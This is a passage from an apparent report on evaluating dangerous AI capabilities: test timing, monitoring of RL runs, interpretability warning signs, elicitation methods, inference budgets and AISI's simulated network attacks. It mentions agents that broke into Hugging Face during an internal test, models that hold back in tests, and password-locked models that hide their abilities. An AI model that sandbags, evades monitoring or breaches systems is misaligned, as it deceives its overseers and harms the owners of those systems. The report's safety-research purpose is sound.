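Using a quick test to decide when to run a full evaluation works only if the test reliably tracks the capability. A biology quiz, for instance, may not track the ability to plan laboratory work. Developers therefore still need to run some full evaluations on fixed dates, partly to check whether the quick tests still track the capabilities.

Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If a weekly test has a 2% chance of a false alarm each time, it will raise about one a year. A developer with ten such tests will get about ten a year, and if each leads to a month-long evaluation, its staff will spend most of the year on them and may start to ignore alarms. An intermediate step, such as repeating the test with better elicitation, would remove many of the false alarms. Similarly, OpenAI holds that a low score on its automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold,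 but doesn't treat a high score as enough to establish that it has.

### Long reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning makes several of the usual triggers less useful. If it adds 10% to a model's total training computation, a trigger based on a fourfold rise in raw computation won't prompt a test, even if the model has learned to write exploits. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy partly avoided this problem by estimating effective compute from a model's results on automated tests in dangerous areas. It tracked improvement from post-training in calendar months because the company had no better measure.

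Waiting until the end of a training run to test is also risky. Suppose a model's success rate at writing exploits rises from 1% in week 4 of a 12-week run to 60% in week 8. A developer that tests only at the end learns of this a month late, and the model may have been running programs on the developer's computers during that month.

Fully testing every checkpoint would be expensive. A complete run of *ExploitBench*, with three trials of up to 300 turns on each of 41 flaws, can take up to 36,900 turns, or about 443,000 if repeated weekly for 12 weeks. A single trial on each of ten flaws takes at most 3,000 turns, so a developer could run this smaller version every week and the complete one only when the score jumps. The developer would have to keep these flaws out of the training tasks, or the score might rise because the model had trained on them. A checkpoint from partway through training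 may follow instructions badly or use tools clumsily, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks a capability than the same score would be for a finished model.

Developers can also set a limit on training before the run begins. Under METR's template, a company must write a safety case before it trains a leading model further. The safety case is an argument, based on test results and scaling laws, that the next stage of training won't take the model past any threshold for which the company isn't prepared. A third party has to approve the case, and the company can't train beyond the amount the case covers. For reinforcement learning, the developer could state the limit as a number of training steps. It could also require a new case before it gives the model a new kind of task or wider network access.

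In the summer of 2026, OpenAI similarly paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned run and used smaller-scale training and tests to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Smaller runs help developers find faults in monitoring and security, but they may not show an ability that appears only late in a large run.

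OpenAI also began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. Automatic detectors check every token the model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computation. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference computation being monitored. Continuous monitoring avoids gaps between tests, but it can't replace the tests because staff learn from it only what the model has done.

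### Internal use before the tests are complete

Companies often let staff use a new model while testing continues, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The frameworks cover this period only partly. Anthropic's 30-day limit starts when the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, which may be some time after staff begin using it. The limit applies only to risks from misalignment and automated research, so a model that had become much better at cyber attacks would not trigger it unless those risks had also grown significantly. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, though for automated research it also requires them for high-risk internal use. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use in some cases, for risks from a model evading oversight.

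The companies have a reasonable argument for treating misuse by employees differently from misuse by the public, because employees are far fewer and easier to supervise. But the agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, without any employee trying to misuse them. A model with strong cyber abilities therefore needs testing before staff connect it to real systems, even if the developer trusts every employee.

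Making everyone wait for the complete results would have a drawback too, because staff use reveals problems that short tests miss. If 1,000 employees each have 50 interactions a day with a model, something that happens once in 100,000 interactions will occur about every two days. A developer can get much of this benefit at lower risk by widening access in steps. Before anyone uses the model, the developer could run the automated tests of its ability to carry out cyber attacks and evade oversight. A small group could then work with it on isolated computers, with monitoring, while specialists carry out the full assessment. Access to credentials, the internet and long unsupervised sessions would come last. The developer should decide in advance which results would stop each step, because withdrawing a model becomes harder once hundreds of people rely on it.

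### Retesting after release

OpenAI treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. The result therefore becomes less reliable over time. If a model scored half the alert threshold on release day and better scaffolds double its score within a year, it will reach the threshold without further training.

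A developer knows when it adds a tool, raises the limit on computing time or lets customers fine-tune a model, so it can rerun the relevant tests before each change. Giving a model a web browser, for instance, is a reason to repeat the cyber tests. But the developer may not know when outsiders build a better scaffold, so it also needs to retest its released models with the best public methods on a regular schedule, and sooner if users report something unexpected. Anthropic's Risk Reports provide such a schedule, since each covers every publicly deployed model. Google DeepMind uses monitoring after release to inform its assessments.

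A developer can't add safeguards to weights it has already published, so before publishing them it should use a much larger buffer, enough to cover improvements in scaffolds and fine-tuning for as long as people are likely to use the model. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large those improvements will be. A four-month doubling time would mean a factor of 64 in just two years, but scaffolds and fine-tuning alone probably won't improve a fixed model that quickly.

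## Watching a model's internals while capabilities form

The tests described so far measure what a model does. Training can change a network's inner workings long before its answers improve, so a developer who examines the network itself might notice a capability earlier. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes from its weights and its activations (the numbers its units produce as they process an input). They use the term "circuit" for a set of connected parts that does one job.

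### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has learned its training examples perfectly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it by training a tiny network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum, 126, is 13 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

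The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and found that it adds by rotation:

1. It turns each number into an angle. If 113 is a full turn, 55 becomes 175° and 71 becomes 226°.
2. It adds the angles. The total is 401°, which points in the same direction as 41°.
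3. It compares this direction with the angle of every possible answer, and scores each answer by the cosine of the difference. The angle for 13 is 41°, so 13 gets the highest possible score, 1.

With these angles alone, 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 13. The network therefore does the calculation at five other frequencies, with angles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. If the five count equally, 13 scores 5 in total and 14 scores about −2. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before.

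The researchers then went back through the training run with two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, and it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when those five are removed, and it rises as the network starts to rely on rotation instead of memorised answers.

| Epochs | Results on new sums | Inside the network |
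|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Poor | The network memorises the training sums and makes no use of the five frequencies. |
| 1,400–9,400 | Still poor | The rotation circuit forms and gradually takes over on the training sums. |
| 9,400–14,000 | Sudden improvement | Training removes the memorised answers. |

An evaluator who tested the network at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised its training sums, although most of the circuit for addition was in place. The ability emerged with more training on the same sums, probably because of weight decay, a setting that steadily pushes the weights towards zero. Rotation takes smaller weights than memorising answers, so once rotation works, training strengthens it and removes the memorised answers. The network never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure.

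The researchers learned which five frequencies to track from the finished network, so they couldn't have used these measures during the first run. They also couldn't predict when the sudden improvement would come. Grokking depended on a shortage of training data. With enough data, the network still improved abruptly, but on training sums and new sums at the same time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that nobody has shown that numerical findings about grokking carry over to the pretraining of large language models. They do cite similar delays elsewhere. In one study, circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge seemed to have stopped improving, and rapid improvement followed.

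### Capabilities that ordinary prompts miss

Prompting can fail to elicit a capability that a model has already acquired. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then used numbers specifying colour and size to prompt the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. In some of the five runs, the models drew these almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, but in others they never did.

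The researchers also tried two other ways to elicit the ability at each checkpoint. One was to add the model's internal representation of "blue" directly to its activations, and the other was to exaggerate the prompt by asking for a stronger blue than they wanted. Both methods started working at about step 6,000 in all five runs. Neither worked much earlier, which is good evidence that the methods were not supplying the ability themselves.

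Park and colleagues suggest that the model spends the remaining steps learning to connect prompts to an ability it already has. To check this, they put the part of a finished model that processes prompts into earlier checkpoints. These hybrids began to draw small blue circles at about the same point in training as models given the exaggerated prompts.

In a more realistic test with photographs of faces, the models never learned to draw women with hats from ordinary prompts, even after 2 million training steps. When the researchers changed the models' activations instead, accuracy rose at around 500,000 steps. A developer that relied on ordinary prompts would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked this ability.

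The exaggerated prompt changed only the input, so under Harding and Sharadin's definition the circle-drawing models had the capability by step 6,000. Better elicitation would have revealed it without any study of the network's internals. In the hat case, however, the researchers had to alter the activations, which they could do because they knew which internal direction stood for "hat". Finding the equivalent for a complicated skill such as writing exploits would be much harder. The experiments also used image models combining two simple properties. Park and colleagues say that real concepts are often more complicated, and that their results on realistic data are limited.

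### Induction heads

Language models can continue patterns that appeared earlier in the same text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this ability to a circuit made of two attention heads, parts of a network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", and the latest token is "Mrs":

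1. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, has marked every position with the token that came just before it. The first token of "Dursley" is therefore marked "Mrs".
2. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, looks for a position marked with the current token, "Mrs". It finds the first token of "Dursley".
3. The induction head makes that token more probable as the next one.

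The circuit also works on random tokens, so it is a procedure rather than a memorised list of common phrases. It can also make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became worse at predicting the first mention of Mrs Potter after the circuit formed, because "Dursley" had followed the earlier uses of "Mrs".

The circuit matters because people often instruct a model by putting examples in a prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured how well models learn from earlier text by comparing their loss on the 500th token of a passage with their loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15, so models typically gave the 500th token at most 1.16 times the probability they gave the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4, or 1.5 times the probability, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in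 the same period, but the average loss showed only a small bump.

To test whether the circuit caused the ability, the researchers changed the network's design. A one-layer model can't form the circuit, which normally needs two layers. When they let each head combine information from neighbouring tokens, one layer was enough, and one-layer models gained the ability. Models with more layers gained it earlier than before. In small models made only of attention heads, removing the induction heads took away almost all of the ability. The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers couldn't remove heads from them and had only about 15 checkpoints. Some other change in the same period might explain part of the improvement.

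A developer watching for induction heads would have had little warning, because the heads appeared at about the same time as the ability. The previous-token head is a more promising warning sign because the induction circuit depends on it.

### Forecasting induction in single training runs

Howe tested the previous-token head as a warning sign in the preprint mentioned earlier. The main experiment trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language in which some passages repeat. The models differed only in their random seed, the number that determines choices such as the starting weights. Howe counted induction as present once a model's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats (roughly a sevenfold rise in the probability of the right token) in two consecutive tests. The models reached this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

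The alarm went off when a score for previous-token heads passed a fixed level. The order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the models gained induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training needed to reach induction. The rival rule, based on training loss, ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Although Howe chose the best version of that rule with hindsight, it still came 25 steps too late in the worst case. Early improvements in copying gave no useful information about timing in this experiment.

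To measure false alarms, Howe used 15 models in which induction could not form, ten trained on text without repetition and five with only one layer. None set off the alarm. But this language made the test easy. Each token depended only on the one before it, so a model had little use for a previous-token head unless passages repeated.

The false alarms mentioned earlier, in all ten runs where Howe had blocked induction, came from a second language designed to trigger the rule wrongly. In this language, the next token depended on the last two, so previous-token heads were useful even without repetition. A combined rule, which also required an early improvement in predicting repeated text at the same test, gave no false alarms in the same runs. In the ten runs where induction did form, the combined rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. This is a good result, but with only ten blocked runs,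 the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

The timing rule also needed correction. Howe first forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This forecast was correct in all ten new runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different language. However, halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, made the gap between the alarm and induction 2.27 times as long. A gap of 975 steps would become about 2,200, well outside the forecast.

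Across 80 runs, the alarm typically went off 84% of the way to induction, however many steps separated the two. Howe proposed forecasting induction by multiplying the alarm's step by 1.19, with a range from 1.11 to 1.36. An alarm at step 5,500 would forecast induction at step 6,545, with a range from 6,105 to 7,480. The rule was right in all five runs of a new test with a different learning rate. Nobody knows why the figure is 84%, or whether it would be the same for other capabilities.

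Howe also examined public models. At 1 billion tokens of training, OLMo 2 had the previous-token head but not induction. At the next checkpoint compared, 21 billion tokens, it had both. This order fits the theory, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the warning was very short or lasted nearly 20 billion tokens.

Howe is the preprint's only author. The models were tiny, and all the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card. Howe published the rules and predictions before collecting the data, which makes the results more credible, although the record is in Howe's repository rather than an independent registry. The study covers only one capability, and Howe knew which circuit to watch because Olsson and colleagues had already worked out how induction happens.

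### Looking for change without a known circuit

Researchers can also compare checkpoints without knowing a circuit in advance. They look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as a plural noun. But two checkpoints may represent the same feature differently, so a tool that finds plural nouns in one may work badly on the other.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) addressed this with a crosscoder, a small separate network trained on the activations of several checkpoints at once. It reconstructs all of these activations from one shared list of 16,384 features, using only a few at a time. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to each checkpoint's preference for the right verb form by calculating how that preference would change without the feature.

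They applied this to Pythia 1B, a public model with a billion weights. Its accuracy on the verb test rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% by 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. The features the model used kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, it relied partly on a feature that detected the letters "ans", as in "vans", but this feature's effect later shrank to less than a third of its early size. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", had almost no effect at 1 billion tokens and most of its effect at the end.

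An evaluator who looked only at the score would have missed these changes, but they don't show that the model gained a new ability. It may have found another way to do the same task. Barez and colleagues also warn that features drift between checkpoints even when their meaning stays the same, which can look like a real difference. To decide what to test, a developer could pick out the features that had grown most since the last checkpoint and read the text that activates them most strongly. If several of them concerned memory errors in software, for example, the developer could design a test for that subject. People would still have to interpret the features, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their feature labels are partly subjective.

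Hoogland and colleagues tried to detect stages of training with a single number, the local learning coefficient. Their work belongs to developmental interpretability, the study of how structures form inside a network as it trains. The coefficient, λ, describes how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low. For small ε, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the current loss is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If ε becomes ten times smaller, the volume becomes about 100 times smaller when λ is 2 and 1,000 times smaller when λ is 3. A rise in λ therefore suggests that the network has come to depend on a more complex arrangement of weights.

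According to Barez and colleagues, Hoogland and colleagues found that the coefficient changes at points in training that match known events, such as the formation of particular structures. Developers can track it without a list of capabilities to look for, which is useful if they are worried about unexpected ones. But they can't tell from a change in the coefficient what the network has learned, or whether it is dangerous. Other researchers have calculated versions for individual attention heads, and found a previously unknown circuit for common sequences of tokens. That method takes a lot of computation, and they have demonstrated it only on toy models. Researchers have also mostly matched changes in the coefficient to events they already knew about, and haven't yet shown that they can use it to predict one.

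### How far this is from a warning about dangerous capabilities

Howe describes how a developer could set up an alarm for a capability:

1. Find a circuit that forms before the capability, and an early sign of the capability in the model's behaviour.
2. Record both frequently in many small training runs.
3. Train other models that can't gain the capability, including some in which the circuit is useful for another reason.
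4. Fix the alarm level and the forecast range, then test them on new runs.
5. Repeat the test whenever the training method changes.

The first step is the main obstacle, because no precursor circuit is known for writing exploits or planning a weapon. If researchers found one, it might also form for harmless reasons, as in Howe's misleading language. For example, keeping track of what a program stores in memory helps with ordinary programming as well as with exploits, so an alarm based on that circuit would probably go off for every good coding model. Combining the alarm with early successes on a test such as *ExploitBench* could help, but a developer can already measure those without looking inside the model. To add anything, the internal signal would have to give an earlier warning or still work when a model holds back in tests.

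Blocked runs seem more practical at small scale, because developers can't afford to train a second frontier model just to check an alarm. Researchers have trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data with dangerous biological knowledge removed, and similar training runs could serve as blocked runs for an alarm about biology. The developer would still have to assume that the alarm works the same way in a much larger model. Nanda and colleagues think it plausible that circuits found in small models will help researchers understand parts of large ones, but they are unsure how far current methods can scale.

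The amount of computation may be a smaller problem. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to compare three checkpoints of a model with a billion weights. If processor time rose only in proportion to size, a model with a trillion weights would need about 12,000 processor-hours, which a large developer could supply. The real figure would probably be higher, because this estimate covers only one layer and a larger model is likely to need a longer list of features. Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties in comparing many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion weights.

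Changes in the training method are harder to deal with, because developers make them all the time. In a separate set of 466 grokking runs, Howe tuned an alarm to avoid false alarms under ordinary training, and it gave a median warning of 10,400 steps. The alarm stopped giving useful warning when Howe changed how the networks trained. A simpler alarm kept working but was more prone to false alarms. Moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning is a much bigger change than any Howe made, and many recent gains in capability have come from post-training.

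The warning might also be short. Suppose a model learns to write exploits in week 8 of a 12-week run. If Howe's 84% applied, which nobody has shown, the alarm would come about nine days earlier. That is too little time to build new safeguards, but a developer could cut the model's network access, run a full evaluation or pause the run. If the developer measured the circuit only once a week, it could lose seven of those nine days.

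Barez and colleagues report that no published system carries out the whole process at scale: monitoring a quantity during training, intervening when it leaves an agreed range, and checking the result. The closest work they describe concerns propensities, such as flattery or malice. Researchers found the internal directions that correspond to these traits, and changes along them during fine-tuning closely tracked changes in the model's behaviour.

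A developer can prepare for better methods by saving more checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes 2 terabytes, so 100 checkpoints would take 200 terabytes. If the finished model turned out to have a dangerous capability, researchers could search these checkpoints for a circuit that formed before the capability appeared, then watch for it when the developer trains the next model.

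## Drawing out a model's full capability

The result of testing a checkpoint or a finished model depends on how hard evaluators try to bring out its abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that identifying dangerous capabilities means testing models at the upper limit of what they can do. Evaluators therefore need to search systematically for the combination of prompts, tools and further training that brings out the most capability.

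### A procedure for elicitation

Evaluators first divide their tasks into a development set, on which they improve their methods, and a test set, which they keep for the final measurement. They then work through the following steps:

1. Use a variant of the model that doesn't refuse. A small amount of fine-tuning usually removes refusals, and evaluators should also switch off any separate filters.
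2. Write and revise prompts. A prompt can include solved examples, explain how the tools work and tell the model how much of its computing budget remains.
3. Supply tools and a scaffold. The model needs at least a command line, room to reason step by step and some way of keeping track of tasks too long to fit in its input.
4. Allow many attempts and a large computing budget.
5. Fine-tune the model on good examples of the task. Evaluators who can mark answers but can't produce good ones can use reinforcement learning instead, though with enough of it they may create an ability rather than reveal one.
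6. Read the failed runs, fix what can be fixed, and repeat the earlier steps.
7. Run the best version on the test set, and read those failures too.

Much of this procedure comes from METR's (2024) guidelines for testing how well models work on their own. Interpreting the failed runs takes the most judgment, because a model that scores zero may lack the ability or may never have received the full instructions. METR sorts failures into three types.

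| Type of failure | Examples | What evaluators do about it on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, the software cuts off the instructions, or a necessary file is missing | Fix the problem and rerun the task, repair it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of earlier information | Leave it, after trying to fix such failures on the development set |
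| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, a habit that helps on other tasks | Treat it as spurious, or leave it if a reasonable fix on the development set didn't carry over |

Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, and evaluators find that 40 of the 80 failures were spurious. If they fix the problems and rerun those 40, and the new runs succeed as often as the other 60 did, the score rises from 20% to 33%. If they instead count all 40 as successes, it rises to 60%. Rerunning gives the better estimate, while counting them as successes is quicker and errs on the side of caution.

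When a model's habits cause a spurious failure, an attentive person can usually notice it without expertise in the subject, and the error tends to recur in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are probably has a fixable habit, while one that errs in both directions probably has a real weakness in judging difficulty.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can stop improving their methods once they have fixed every spurious failure on the development set and dealt with all the other major types. They can also stop if they have addressed the five most important causes but new types of failure keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team tests this by trying to beat their score.

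METR also lists warning signs. If the model does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluators may have fitted their methods too closely to particular tasks. If repeated runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the software may be crashing or the model may be guessing. If the overall score falls after evaluators exclude or rerun some tasks, they may have chosen those tasks to make the model look weaker.

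In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR hopes that a small, experienced team could complete this work within a month, but acknowledges that it takes a lot of labour. METR had not carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, and called them informed guesses. Its stopping rule is therefore a reasonable convention, but there is no evidence yet that it leaves only a small elicitation gap.

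### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 95% chance in 300. If its chance per attempt is only 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%.

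To predict what a model can do with many attempts, as with the earlier exploit that worked once in 300, evaluators need its success rate on each task, not an average across tasks. If a model solves one task in 10% of attempts and never solves nine others, its average success rate is 1%. With 300 attempts at each task, it would almost certainly solve only that one, whereas a model with a 1% success rate on every task would solve about 95% of them.

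The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the lower figure is generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right. An attacker can check an exploit by running it, but someone with 300 conflicting laboratory protocols may have no way to tell which one works.

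### AISI's 32-step network attack

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can combine many skills in one long attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

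A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview later completed the first simulated network in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that network before. An attacker whose model succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts.

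These results depended heavily on the computing budget, which AISI measures as the total number of tokens a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million. Evaluators who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have concluded that the models couldn't finish the attack, however many attempts they allowed.

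The simulation was easier than most real attacks in other ways. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report comparing AI agents with people, argues that tests now need active defenders because simpler settings have become too easy for models. Better elicitation can't make up for missing defenders, because it raises the model's score without making the simulation more realistic.

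### Choosing a computing budget

AISI and the security company Irregular found the same effect on shorter cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens.

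The token budget also affects estimates of time horizons. AISI found that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks of about 14 hours. The second figure is an extrapolation and could be well off, because the longest task in AISI's set takes a person 12 hours. Still, a sevenfold gap would greatly affect safety buffers. In the earlier example, a developer with a 40-hour threshold and a four-month doubling time had to act at about 17 hours. If its tests found only a seventh of the model's time horizon, it would have to act at a measured horizon of about 2.4 hours.

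Small token budgets also hide some of the progress between models. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A developer that keeps the same small budget for years can compare its models fairly under that budget, but its tests may understate each new model's capabilities more than they did the previous model's.

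More computation helps more on some kinds of task than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared the amount of computation that published tests typically use with much larger amounts, and averaged the gains over six models.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
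| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software tests already had large budgets, so their small gains aren't surprising. The HealthBench result is more informative because a 625-fold increase added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and least when feedback is weak. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

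To choose a token budget, evaluators can plot the success rate against the number of tokens. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound on the model's capability. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On the 32-step attack, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 couldn't get any further and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. A flat curve may also result from a time limit or a poor scaffold, so evaluators still have to read the failed runs.

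Irregular proposes another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time when each attempt costs $1, 30% when it costs $10, and 40% when it costs $60. The cost per success is $50, $33 and $150 respectively. An attacker who can try repeatedly should choose the $10 attempts, because six of them cost the same as one $60 attempt and give an 88% chance of at least one success instead of 40%.

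Testing only up to the budget with the lowest cost per success can miss tasks that can only be solved in one long attempt, such as the 32-step attack. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading computation over several shorter attempts worked best for answering questions and worst for tasks in which the model changes its surroundings as it works. An attacker who expects to steal $1 million would also be willing to pay $150 for a success. AISI's runs on the shorter tasks cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none cost as much as $60, so both criminals and evaluators can afford large budgets. Most of the evaluators' expense comes from running many tasks several times.

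### How large the gap has been

The idea that people can greatly improve a finished model is older than these results. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expressed such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain. If an improvement makes a model trained with computation C perform as well as an unimproved model trained with computation C′, the gain is C′/C.

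"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed ways to improve a model after its initial training, and estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training computation more than 5 times, on tests that favored them. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt was equivalent to an increase of more than 26 times on one set of language tests, and prompting a model to reason step by step to more than 9 times on many tests. Using a second model to pick the best of 100 answers was equivalent to more than 26 times on a mathematics test. Fine-tuning a model for such improvements typically used less than 1% of the original training computation, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model that cost $50 million to train, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000.

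Davidson and colleagues calculated these figures from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single one. A developer also can't multiply the figures together, since two methods may fix the same weakness. Developers now train many models to reason step by step by default, so a current model may already include some of these gains. The survey is still good evidence that improvements were often large and cheap, which is why the researchers recommended a safety buffer.

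Academic research often leaves a wider gap because it uses weak elicitation and also tests older models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers on medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. It used Epoch AI's index to compare the model tested in 12,668 of them with the best one publicly available at the time. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag was growing by about four points a year.

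That figure relies on estimated test dates for most papers, since only 18.4% of the papers with analysable full text gave a date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model scored on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have inflated the larger figure, or researchers who report dates may also choose better models.

The findings on elicitation don't depend on those dates. Only 21.2% of the full papers on models that can reason before answering disclosed whether reasoning was on. Yet about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with better models, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change. But a developer or government should check which model the researchers tested, when, and with what tools and budget before relying on a claim that "AI can't do" a dangerous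 task.

### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

Evaluators normally can't measure the elicitation gap directly, because they don't know a model's full ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this by hiding abilities they knew a model had. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score with it.

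The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights and four kinds of task: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. How much ability the researchers recovered depended on what they could use for training.

| What the researchers had | How much hidden ability they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good example answers | Nearly all on three of the four tasks. One example was often enough for most of it when answers were long, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred |
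| Good examples from only one of the locked subjects | Usually about as much as with examples from all of them |
| Good examples from a subject outside the locked ones | Much less |
| Examples from a weaker model that was often wrong | Often only part, however many examples they used |
| A way to mark answers, and a model that was sometimes right | Most of it |
| A way to mark answers, and a model that was almost never right | Little or none |

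Explaining mistakes in code was the exception among the four tasks. Even with many good examples, the models performed well below their level with the password, probably because they couldn't imitate those particular examples well. When the researchers used examples that the unlocked model might have written, the models recovered nearly all of the missing performance.

Fine-tuning worked across subjects even when the researchers had used a different password for each one. But examples from outside the locked subjects were not very effective. This matters to developers that would rather not train a model on dangerous material, because fine-tuning only on harmless tasks might leave a dangerous ability hidden.

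Reinforcement learning failed when the model had almost no correct answers to learn from. In one method, the model produced 640 answers each round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. A model that is right 1% of the time would produce about six correct answers in a round, while one that is right 0.01% of the time would have a 6% chance of producing any. Without the password, the models in the experiments still gave weak imitations of good answers, which made training easier, whereas a real model that hides an ability might never attempt the task.

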